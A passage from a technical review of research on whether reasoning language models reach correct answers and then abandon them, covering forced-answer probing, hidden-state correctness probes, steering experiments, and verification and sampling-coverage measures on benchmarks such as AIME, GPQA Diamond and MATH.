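In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether wrong responses contain a line of reasoning that would have led to the right answer if the model had pursued it. This is a broader test than checking whether the right answer itself appears. They call the failure to pursue such a line "underthinking". They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on hard mathematics and science questions.

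Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, divided each response into "thoughts" by finding expressions such as "alternatively" and deciding whether each one marked a real change of approach. On AIME problems from 2024, wrong responses changed approach 418% more often than correct ones and used 225% more tokens. This doesn't show that changing approach causes mistakes, because hard problems could lead to both. On MATH-500, the number of thoughts rose with the difficulty of the problem.

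Wang and colleagues used two R1-Distill models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, to judge the thoughts. Each model received the problem, one thought and the correct answer, then assessed whether the thought could lead to that answer and gave a confidence score of up to 2. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it a 2. By this standard, over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, often near the beginning.

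Their underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

ξ = (1/N) · Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ)

N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the response adds nothing to the score. In one example, QwQ produced 25 thoughts in 7,681 tokens. The first thought ended after 411 tokens and the judges accepted it as correct, so the response scores 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946.

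In that first thought, QwQ identified two equations in the problem as resembling those of ellipses, one centred at (0, 0) and the other at (20, 11). Setting the two expressions equal was a valid approach, but QwQ had not yet solved the problem, so it had no answer to recognise or lose. It used about 7,270 more tokens on other approaches and finally guessed. QwQ abandoned a promising start and needed to keep working on the same approach, whereas a model that has already reached the right answer needs to stop.

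The score also combines how often correct thoughts occur with how early they occur. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the wrong responses began with a correct thought and the rest had none, or that every wrong response had its first correct thought halfway through. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 had average scores between 0.37 and 0.65, depending on the test. The lowest, DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME 2024, comes from just eight wrong responses.

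The figure of over 70% also depends on how reliable the judges are. Wang and colleagues tested them on the last thought in each of 90 responses to AIME problems, where they could compare the verdict with the actual result. The judges correctly classified 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones. At that rate, if their errors are independent, the chance that they would accept at least one thought in a response with six incorrect thoughts and no correct ones is 1 − 0.818⁶, or 70%. The real chance is probably lower, since a judge that misreads a problem may do so repeatedly. Even so, incorrect thoughts that the judges accepted could account for much of the result. The test also covered only final thoughts, and a thought that breaks off early may be harder to judge.

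Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models stay with each approach for longer. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, and these scores determine each token's probability. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, the researchers subtracted 3 from the scores of tokens that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". This penalty would reduce a probability of 50% to about 5%.

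On AIME 2024, the penalty raised QwQ's accuracy from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 responses to each problem. The gains were only 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.6 points on the hardest problems in MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 73.8% to 74.8% on AIME 2024, even though the average number of switching tokens in its responses fell from 13.8 to 5.7. If changing approach too soon were the main reason for its mistakes, cutting these tokens by more than half should have helped more. Even this small gain is uncertain, because when Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty for QwQ on earlier AIME problems, accuracy varied between 35.2% and 39.8% depending on how long the penalty lasted, without a steady trend. Simply instructing DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4%.

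Taking the shortest of 16 responses to each AIME 2024 problem worked better than the penalty, though it uses far more computation. It raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 61.3% to 77.5%, while the penalty alone added less than 3 points. For this model, longer responses were evidently more likely to be wrong, whatever the reason for their length.

### Forcing answers along the way

A forced answer shows directly what the model would say at a given point in its reasoning, so there is no need to search the text or judge a half-finished argument. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, forced answers on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro from five freely available models, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss series. For each question, they let the model write a full chain of thought and cut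 copies of it after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its tokens. They then closed the reasoning, had the model produce a single token, and recorded the probability of each answer letter, taking the most probable letter as the forced answer. They did the same with no reasoning and with the complete chain.

On average, the full chain of reasoning raised accuracy from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% on GPQA Diamond, and from 40–50% to 61–79% on MMLU-Pro. To check that the chain's content caused the gain, Ballon and colleagues replaced it with other text of the same length. Random tokens changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +4.2 points. Reasoning about a different question changed it by between −18.4 and +3.0 points, so fluent but irrelevant reasoning can lower accuracy substantially. The model's own chain with its tokens in random order added at most 10.8 points, compared with at least 18.1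 for the intact chain.

The models were right with no reasoning but wrong with the full chain on 7–11% of the GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of the MMLU-Pro questions. These figures leave out questions where a model started wrong, found the right answer halfway through, and ended wrong.

Some of the reversals also came from formatting rather than reasoning. In 27% of its chains, Qwen3-8B used a formatting command that puts a box around the answer. After such a chain, the forced answer tended to be "A" regardless of the question, and the model's accuracy dropped noticeably over the last tenth of the chain. These changes look like lost answers in the data, but the model may have reached the right option in its reasoning and kept it.

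Ballon and colleagues also took partial chains after which one model gave a wrong answer when forced to answer, and passed them to another model, usually a stronger one. On GPQA Diamond, the second model gave the same wrong answer in 28–51% of cases when it had to answer immediately after the first 20% of the chain, and in 50–66% after the first 80%. When it could continue reasoning before answering, the figures were 15–33% and 30–57%. Some of the increase is probably because chains still heading for a wrong answer at 80% tend to belong to harder questions. But the results are also consistent with a model finding it hard to abandon a wrong answer once much of the text supports it.

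A later experiment from 2026 used the same method on Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. It tested a hypothesis called "fragile correctness", which is that a model can favour the right answer at some point but would move away from it if it kept reasoning. A question counted as a loss if the forced answer was right at some checkpoint and the final answer was wrong. Gemma lost 122 of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions (12.2%) and 57 of 198 GPQA Diamond questions (28.8%), or 14.9% of all 1,198.

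These rates are well above those of Ballon and colleagues, as expected from a count that includes every checkpoint. A stricter count in the same experiment includes only 52 of Gemma's losses, or 4.3% of all questions. Its rates of 3.7% on MMLU-Pro and 7.6% on GPQA Diamond are close to those of Ballon and colleagues. The similar rates suggest that the stricter count may also compare only the answer without reasoning and the final answer.

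When Gemma answered the lost questions again from the beginning, it lost 46.8% of them a second time on each test. It lost far fewer of the questions that it had originally finished correctly or had got wrong throughout. On about a quarter of all the lost questions, Gemma gave the right answer a probability above 0.9 at some checkpoint of the new attempt and then lost it again. Losses are therefore concentrated on certain questions, but these may just be questions on which Gemma is unsure and keeps changing its guess.

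The experiment also tested whether a probe could detect that Gemma was about to lose a right answer, in time to stop the reasoning. The probes were trained on 13,500 checkpoints, 8% of which had a right answer that Gemma later lost. Stopping on the best probe's signal raised accuracy by at most 5.2 points on the questions where Gemma lost a right answer. Only 14.9% of questions were of this kind, so the gain over the full set would be about 0.8 points, before subtracting any right answers that Gemma would have reached by continuing. A probe trained to predict whether the current answer was correct did slightly worse.

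### The rates on one base

The published rates look more similar than they are because some are shares of wrong answers and others are shares of all questions. Here they are together:

| What counts as a loss | Model and test | Share of wrong answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unnecessary step, identified by a reader | text-davinci-002, MultiArith | 10% | about 2% |
| The right answer appears word for word in the log | Four models, Japanese riddles | 5–39% | 4–25% |
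| A judge model accepts at least one line of thought | QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | over 70% | over 37% |
| The same | DeepSeek-R1, hardest MATH-500 problems | over 70% | over 5% |
| Right with no reasoning, wrong with the full chain | Five models, GPQA Diamond | not reported | 7–11% |
| The same | Five models, MMLU-Pro | not reported | 4–5% |
| Right at any checkpoint, wrong at the end | Gemma 4 12B, GPQA Diamond | not reported | 28.8% |
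| The same | Gemma 4 12B, MMLU-Pro | not reported | 12.2% |

The last column for QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 assumes that Wang and colleagues' overall figure for wrong responses, over 70%, holds for each model and test. The resulting shares of all answers differ widely because QwQ got 53.3% of the AIME problems wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 got 7.5% of the MATH-500 problems wrong. A high rate among wrong answers can therefore affect few answers overall if a model is rarely wrong.

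### How many losses guessing would produce

A model that guesses will sometimes land on the right option and then leave it. Suppose a chain contains three independent guesses on a question with *k* options. The last guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k, and at least one of the first two is right with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)². The chance of a loss is the product of the two:

(1 − 1/k) · (1 − (1 − 1/k)²)

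With four options, as on GPQA Diamond, this is 0.75 × 0.4375, or 33%. With ten, as on most MMLU-Pro questions, it is 0.9 × 0.19, or 17%. A model that guessed at random would therefore appear to find the right answer and then lose it on about a third of GPQA Diamond questions.

Gemma's rates of 28.8% and 12.2% are a little below these figures. Gemma can answer many of the questions without guessing, so three guesses on each of the rest would not produce all its losses. But the experiment forced an answer at ten points before the end of the chain, and with ten independent guesses the chance of a loss rises to 69% with four options and 55% with ten. Gemma would match its observed rates if it guessed afresh each time on about two-fifths of the GPQA Diamond questions and a little over a fifth of the MMLU-Pro questions. Real forced answers are not independent, because each chain builds on what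 came before, so the calculation shows only that guessing could produce rates this high.

The results of Ballon and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, since they involve just one early answer and one final one. Consider only the questions that a model finally gets wrong. If its answers to them without reasoning were blind guesses, one in four would be right on GPQA Diamond and about one in ten on MMLU-Pro:

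- On GPQA Diamond, the models finished wrong on 27–51% of the questions, so blind guessing would produce losses on about 7–13%. Ballon and colleagues found 7–11%.
- On MMLU-Pro, they finished wrong on 21–39%, so blind guessing would produce losses on about 2–4%. Ballon and colleagues found 4–5%.

Guessing alone could therefore explain the losses on GPQA Diamond. The losses on MMLU-Pro are slightly more frequent than blind guessing predicts, but a model that can rule out a few of the ten options will guess right more often than one time in ten. Such partial knowledge could explain the excess even if the model never worked out the answer and then dropped it.

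Two findings about Gemma are harder to attribute entirely to guessing. It repeated its losses equally often on both tests, whereas blind guessing would produce fewer repeats with ten options than with four. It also lost some answers to which it had given a probability above 0.9. But a high probability is only weak evidence that a model had solved the question. Ballon and colleagues found that their models grew more confident in both right and wrong answers as they reasoned. Early in the chain, the models were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, by 5–15 points on GPQA Diamond and 10–30 points on MMLU-Pro, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end.

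Sampling many continuations from the point where the right answer appeared would show whether the model lost it by chance. If nearly all continuations keep the answer, the original loss was bad luck. If most lose it, the model was unlikely to end with that answer, but that would also be true if it had first reached the answer by a lucky guess. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses this kind of measure, the share of continuations from a partial solution that reach the correct answer. It also cites Bigelow and colleagues' finding that much of the apparent change in such estimates from one token to the next is sampling noise.

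The best evidence of failed recognition comes from the arithmetic problems, where a blind guess is very unlikely to be right and the chain shows how the model reached its answer. In the restaurant and video-game problems, text-davinci-002 derived the right amount by valid steps and then changed it to a wrong one. The riddle counts probably include many real failures too, since the answers are open-ended, but someone would have to read the logs to separate candidate answers from words that merely occur there. The multiple-choice counts may consist largely of guesses, and the judge's count includes approaches that never reached an answer. The clearest cases are also among the rarest, at about 2% of MultiArith problems, and that figure is based on five chains from a 2022 model. Reading a current reasoning model's long chains in the same way, on problems with open-ended answers, would give a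 much better estimate of how often models now fail to recognise an answer they have found.

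## What a model's hidden states register about whether an answer is right

Text-davinci-002 calculated that the restaurant bill was 35 dollars and then added eight children to it, but its text did not show whether it had registered 35 as the answer. A model's hidden states could carry such a signal even when its text does not. Zhang and colleagues looked for this signal in six reasoning models, five from the R1-Distill series (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

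Zhang and colleagues' probes score each candidate answer from the hidden state at the end of its chunk of the chain. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 problems from MATH gave 6,259 candidates, 77% of them right. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and test, they settled on the simplest kind of probe, a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so extracting the signal, where there is one, evidently doesn't require a complex probe.

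### Scoring a probe

ROC-AUC, or AUC for short, measures how well a probe ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong candidate in which the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If three right candidates score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right candidate has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

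Calibration error measures how far a probe's probabilities are from the share of answers that are actually right. Suppose a probe gives 60 candidate answers a 90% chance of being right, and 51 of them (85%) are. It gives another 40 a 30% chance, and 16 of them (40%) are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error, weighted by the number of candidates, is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

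A probe can have a low calibration error and still be poor at telling right candidates from wrong ones. If 77% of candidates are right, a probe that gives every candidate a 77% chance has no calibration error, but its AUC is 0.5. The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K came close to this. Its calibration error was only 0.03, but its other scores imply that it accepted nearly all the wrong candidates along with the right ones.

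### What Zhang and colleagues found

Zhang and colleagues report AUCs above 0.7 for all their probes when the training and test questions came from the same source, but they also report 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 104 candidates from 25 problems. Calibration error was below 0.10 in 18 of the 24 cases. Four of the six exceptions were on AIME, where the error reached 0.14, and another was QwQ-32B on MATH, at 0.13.

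They also tested each probe on questions from other sources. These are the AUCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes trained on mathematics did poorly on the logic puzzles, with AUCs of 0.56 and 0.63. Even a probe trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67 on them, so the low scores may reflect a weak signal in this model rather than a failure to transfer. The probe trained on puzzles ranked mathematical answers fairly well, but its probabilities were much less reliable, with a calibration error of 0.31 on AIME. For the other five models, probes trained on mathematics had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.76 on logic. We can't tell how much those probes lost in transfer, because the published tables repeat the same-source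 scores of R1-Distill-Llama-8B for every model, apparently by mistake.

The signal was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model from the same family as R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains strengthens it. But the comparison is uneven. The non-reasoning model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

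They then used the probe to decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop on MATH problems. As soon as a candidate's score passed a threshold, they cut off the chain and took that candidate as the final answer. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and gave an accuracy of 88.2%, against 88.6% for the full chains. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no change in accuracy. With a similar number of tokens, always stopping after a fixed number of candidates gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, against 87.4% for the probe.

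The probe therefore saved time but did not raise accuracy. If R1-Distill-Llama-8B often found the right answer and then abandoned it, stopping early with a good probe should have preserved some of those answers. Perhaps this was rare on these problems, or perhaps the probe preserved some right answers but stopped the model too early on about as many other problems.

### Predicting success before there is an answer

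Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether a candidate would be correct before the model had written it, by training the probe on hidden states from earlier paragraphs of each chunk. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway, 74% just before the end and 79% at the end. But the precision and recall they report for the same model and test imply that about 70% of the test candidates were correct, so calling every candidate correct would have been more accurate than the early predictions. AUC also rose along the chunk, which is better evidence of a signal that grows as the model nears the answer.

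Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tried to predict, before a model had written anything, whether its answer would be right. They used a chain-of-thought prompt to give three sets of mathematical problems to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model. They balanced the data so that half the answers were right and guessing would score 50%. Their probe, which used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, predicted success with 60% to 76% accuracy. BERT, an older language model they trained to make the same prediction from the text alone, scored 54% to 69%.

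Before the chain begins, there is no reasoning to assess, so the probe can only be using information about the question in the model's hidden states, such as how hard questions of that kind are for the model. Giving the probe more of the chain often made little difference. On olympiad problems, its accuracy for Llama was 76.4% before the chain began and 75.9% after it was complete, but on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy rose from 60% to 69.4%.

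A probe can also predict that a model will succeed before the model has the answer. Afzal and colleagues stopped Llama 30% of the way through 100 olympiad chains and told it to answer at once. It got 18 right, about the same as the 19 it got right with no chain. At that stage, Llama had not yet solved most of the problems it was going to solve, but the probe could still predict with about 74% accuracy whether it would solve each one.

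### Larger models

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on nine models, including Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether a chain had ended in the right answer. Each whole chain was one example, with no separate candidate answers. The most thoroughly tested probe, for Qwen2.5-3B, had an AUC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. Qwen2.5-3B is not a reasoning model, so a strong signal doesn't require long-chain training.

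The AUC of 0.977 that Yuan and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-72B is limited evidence that the signal persists in larger models. They obtained it by cross-validation on 100 problems, repeatedly training the probe on four-fifths of them and testing it on the rest, and they used the same scores to choose the layer. The model also solved only 33% of those problems, against 53% for the 3-billion-parameter version. It seems unlikely that a much larger model from the same series would do so much worse unless something had gone wrong with its output or the scoring. If so, the probe may have been detecting that malfunction. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) covers a still larger model, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, but its probes detect which answer the model favours, not whether that answer is right.

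### Is the probe only reading the difficulty of the problem?

Easy problems produce mostly right answers and hard ones mostly wrong answers. A probe that detects only difficulty would therefore rank right answers above wrong ones most of the time, without registering anything about a particular answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* sets out this objection by splitting the pairs behind an AUC into those from the same problem and those from different problems:

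AUC = λ · AUC(same problem) + (1 − λ) · AUC(different problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. A probe that detects only difficulty gives both answers in such a pair the same score, so its same-problem AUC is 0.5. In most data λ is tiny. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that about 99% of pairs came from different problems. A score based on the model's certainty about its tokens had an AUC of 0.801 on those pairs but only 0.583 on same-problem pairs. Its overall AUC was 0.799, which hides the weak same-problem result.

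The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' results. Their MATH test for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had 3,380 candidates from 491 problems, or about seven per problem. About 70% of the candidates were right, which makes roughly 2.4 million pairs of a right and a wrong candidate. If every problem had seven candidates, at most 12 of these pairs could come from each problem, or fewer than 6,000 in total. The AUC of 0.84 therefore barely measures whether the probe can tell a right candidate from a wrong one in the same chain, which is the comparison that matters for answer loss.

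Their stopping experiment doesn't show whether the probe detects correctness or only difficulty either. A probe that detected only difficulty would stop the model early on easy problems and let it continue on hard ones, which alone could work better than using a fixed number of candidates. Difficulty is a harder way to explain the increase in AUC towards the end of each chunk, because the problem stays the same while the model works on it.

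*It's the Problem, Not the Path* shows how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is right. For 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers, it predicted whether each was right from the results of other attempts at the same problem, without using the answer's own text or any hidden states. The AUC was 0.873, higher than most of the figures in the table above, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

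The same work reconstructed a result from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which had predicted success from hidden states early in the chain. A probe that read R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's first four tokens had an AUC of 0.849 across problems. On 22 problems that the model solved only some of the time, the AUC within each problem averaged 0.496, no better than chance. A new probe trained on differences within problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, and most of that signal came from three problems. These tests covered only the opening of the chain, before the model has a candidate answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* did not test the later positions that Zhang and colleagues used, but it predicts that measuring AUC within problems would shrink their results substantially.

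Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong chains within the same problem, later in the chain. They sampled five chains for each of 50 problems and used the problems that had both right and wrong ones. In four non-reasoning models, wrong chains had higher error scores on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to AUCs of about 0.54 to 0.69, far below the 0.95 across problems. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model they tested, wrong chains had slightly lower error scores, but the difference was not significant. Each comparison used between 13 and 24 problems.

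Yuan and colleagues also used the probe to choose the best of 12 answers to the same problem. They present this as a failed attempt to use the signal, but it also tests whether the probe can separate right from wrong answers to a single problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice.

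Following the probe's score within a single chain gives more encouraging evidence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* used repeated continuations to find the step at which a wrong chain became unlikely to recover, with at most about one continuation in ten still reaching the right answer. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's predicted correctness was lower at that step than at steps in similar positions in the same chain. Qwen3-4B showed no detectable difference, but it had only about a tenth as many cases. Even in the larger model, the drop was usually too small to act on. At the end of 81% of such chains, the probe still rated the answer at least 50% likely to be right. These chains were on course for the right answer and then lost it, so the probe is least useful for a problem that closely resembles answer loss.

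### What the labels add

A probe is trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so it may combine features of the hidden state in a way the model never does. Yuan and colleagues also tried a method that looks for a true-or-false direction in the same hidden states without using labels. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the probe, so much of the probe's success depended on the labels.

How a probe ranks wrong chains also depends on how it was trained. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compared two probes on the same layers of Qwen3-8B, one trained on final answers and the other mainly on how often continuations succeeded. Both scored pairs of wrong chains in which one chain could no longer recover and the other still could have. The first probe gave the unrecoverable chain the higher score in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in 40%. Since the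 two probes can rank chains in opposite orders from the same hidden states, neither ranking is simply the model's own assessment.

Some of the information is also in the text. In the same study, a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached an AUC of 0.77 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.81 for the probe. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap after the first step of reasoning, with 0.79 for the probe and 0.59 for a classifier based on word counts. But their probe result comes from only 89 chains, and word counts are a weak way to judge reasoning.

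*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) combined both controls, on models that run the text through the same layers several times. It compared right and wrong answers to the same question, using 48 tokens from before the final answer. The probe picked the right answer in 71% of 237 pairs, so it was detecting more than the question's difficulty. But a word-count classifier given the same tokens picked the right answer in 76%. The right answer usually came later than the wrong one, and in the pairs where it did not, the probe was close to chance at 52%. The probe had probably learned that answers the model commits to early tend to be wrong.

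### A readable signal and a used one

Even a signal that passed all these tests might have no effect on what the model does. Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models register correctness but don't use it, because they keep writing after the probe predicts with high confidence that the answer is right. But a model could use the signal and still continue, for example because its training rewarded checking. To find out whether it uses the signal, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. In this method, called steering, they add some multiple of a direction, such as the probe's weights, to the hidden state while the model is running.

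In one narrow setting, the signal does control behaviour. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), Lee, Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another, labelling each failed attempt "not 28" and a successful one "this works". Just before the label, a probe could detect whether the model had found a solution, usually with over 90% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to its hidden states made the model claim to have found a solution when it hadn't, or reject a correct one.

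Lee and colleagues then switched off three of the model's 576 attention heads, the components that gather information from other positions. On nearly all of 300 puzzles it had solved before, the model no longer accepted the right answer and kept searching. This reproduces the gap between finding an answer and recognising it, and here the cause is known to be the disabled heads. Switching off similar heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mostly had a temporary effect, in which the model labelled a correct solution wrong and then corrected the error.

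Countdown is an unusually easy case because the target is in the prompt, so checking an answer only requires comparing two numbers. The probe also reads the hidden state just before the model writes its verdict, so pushing that state along the probe's direction comes close to choosing the next word. Most mathematical problems have no target to compare with, and the model may write several sentences before it accepts or rejects a candidate answer.

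Attempts to improve reasoning by steering have mostly failed. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, on a version of Countdown that lets it go back to an earlier step. By the end of the chain, probes predicted with an AUC of about 0.94 whether its answer would be right. Steering along the same kinds of direction, at many positions and strengths, brought no consistent gain. In one of the better results, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 others wrong. Yuan and colleagues subtracted their error direction and gained at most 4 points, while the strongest steering lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 6 points. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

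That conclusion goes further than the experiments justify, at least for recognition. Knowing that 43 dollars is wrong doesn't tell a model that the answer is 35, so a signal could determine which answers the model accepts without helping it find better ones. The results don't conflict, because Lee and colleagues changed the model's verdicts, whereas Nwadike and Yuan and their colleagues tried to change the quality of its reasoning. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) also supports an effect on verdicts, since steering made a model that checks solutions step by step stricter or more lenient. But a stricter checker may reject more answers of every kind without getting better at telling right from wrong.

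In their other main test, Yuan and colleagues replaced the hidden states in one chain with those from a correct chain. For Qwen2.5-3B, this lowered accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two sets of states lowered it to zero. Because these interventions broke the model's output, they can't show what the original states were doing. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used a gentler intervention, moving the hidden state of a single token from a chain into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. On GSM8K this often produced the correct answer, even when the chain had ended in a wrong one. The model can evidently use the information in those states when it is moved to the right place, though this doesn't show that the model had marked the answer as correct.

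A more direct test would be to take an ordinary mathematical chain of thought, steer the model towards "correct" at the end of a right candidate answer, and count how often it stops there or keeps that answer to the end. Zhang and colleagues did not try steering. They trained their probes on the last layer, which would be a poor place to steer because, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, the model has finished most of its computation for that token by then. The last layer's state can affect later text only through the next token the model picks, because later positions draw on the earlier layers. The test would therefore need a direction from a middle layer. It would also need random pushes of the same size for comparison, and some wrong candidates, to check that steering had not just made the model more likely to accept any answer.

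## How well a model judges answers when asked

A simpler way to test recognition than training a probe is to show the model an answer and ask whether it is right, or to show it several and ask which is best. This should be easier than recognising an answer in the middle of a chain of thought, where the model isn't told which candidate to judge. A model that fails when asked directly is therefore unlikely to do well within a chain of thought, but one that passes could still miss a correct answer in its reasoning.

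### Is checking easier than solving?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by checking its own work. The model writes many answers to each problem, scores them, and keeps only those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers:

gap = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, J is accuracy, û is the score given to an answer, and w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for keep and 0 for discard. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem and 40 are right. When it checks them, it accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 60% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 20 points. The relative gap divides this by the 60 points between 40% and perfect accuracy, which gives one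 third.

As defined, the filtering happens separately for each problem, so a model that could only tell how hard a problem is would have a gap of zero. The measure therefore avoids the main objection to the probe results.

Checking should be easier than solving when there is a shortcut. To fill in a Sudoku grid, a solver may have to try many combinations, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers. In the ticket problem that text-davinci-002 lost, a ride costing 81 dollars and four leftover tickets worth 36 add up to the 117 dollars Adam paid. Trivia questions offer no such shortcut, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't confirm it either. Song and colleagues tested both kinds of task on Alibaba's Qwen-2 models, with these results in percent and percentage points:

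| Task | Measure | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Accuracy | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Trivia questions | Gap | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | Accuracy | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | Gap | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

The trivia results are as expected. On Sudoku, checking almost tripled the accuracy of the largest model but did not help the smaller ones, even though checking a 4 by 4 grid is very simple. Song and colleagues suggest that most models have seen people check mathematics in their training text but not Sudoku, which may leave them unable to carry out the check.

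When the models scored their own GSM8K answers on a scale from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the size of the checker and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers, since a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. All of these were base models, without the further training that produces a chat assistant or a reasoning model.

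### Having the right answer among many

Sampling a model repeatedly separates finding an answer from choosing it. Coverage is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If researchers draw n samples and c of them are right, they can estimate it with the formula

coverage at k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no right answer.

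Suppose that three of ten samples give the right answer, four share the same wrong answer, and the other three are each wrong in a different way. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 21 contain no right answer, so coverage at five samples is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. A perfect judge would find the right answer in 92% of groups, but majority voting, which takes the most common answer, would find it in only about 35%, with ties broken at random. With all ten samples, majority voting picks the wrong answer by four votes to three.

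Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found a far larger difference in practice. They drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, by taking the answer that a reward model (a separate model trained to score responses) rated highest, and by a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

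*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of majority voting converges to a limit set by how the model distributes its answers. More samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, so they don't help if that answer is wrong.

High coverage doesn't always mean that the model solved the problems, because in 10,000 attempts it can reach the right number by accident. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains that ended in a right answer on GSM8K and found over 90% of them valid, even on problems the model rarely got right. They did not do the same for MATH, where accidents seem more likely. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of the MATH problems on a single attempt, reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts, and it seems unlikely that such a weak model worked out that many answers.

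*First-Step Advantage* (Jain, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports results with fewer samples. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B trailed GPT-4 by nearly 50 points with one sample each, but by less than 10 points in coverage with 35. Jain and colleagues conclude that smaller models can solve the problems but struggle to select the right chain. But Mistral wrote each chain separately and never had to choose between them. A model that solves a problem on only 5% of its attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in 35, which is a sign of unreliable solving rather than of failing to recognise a solution.

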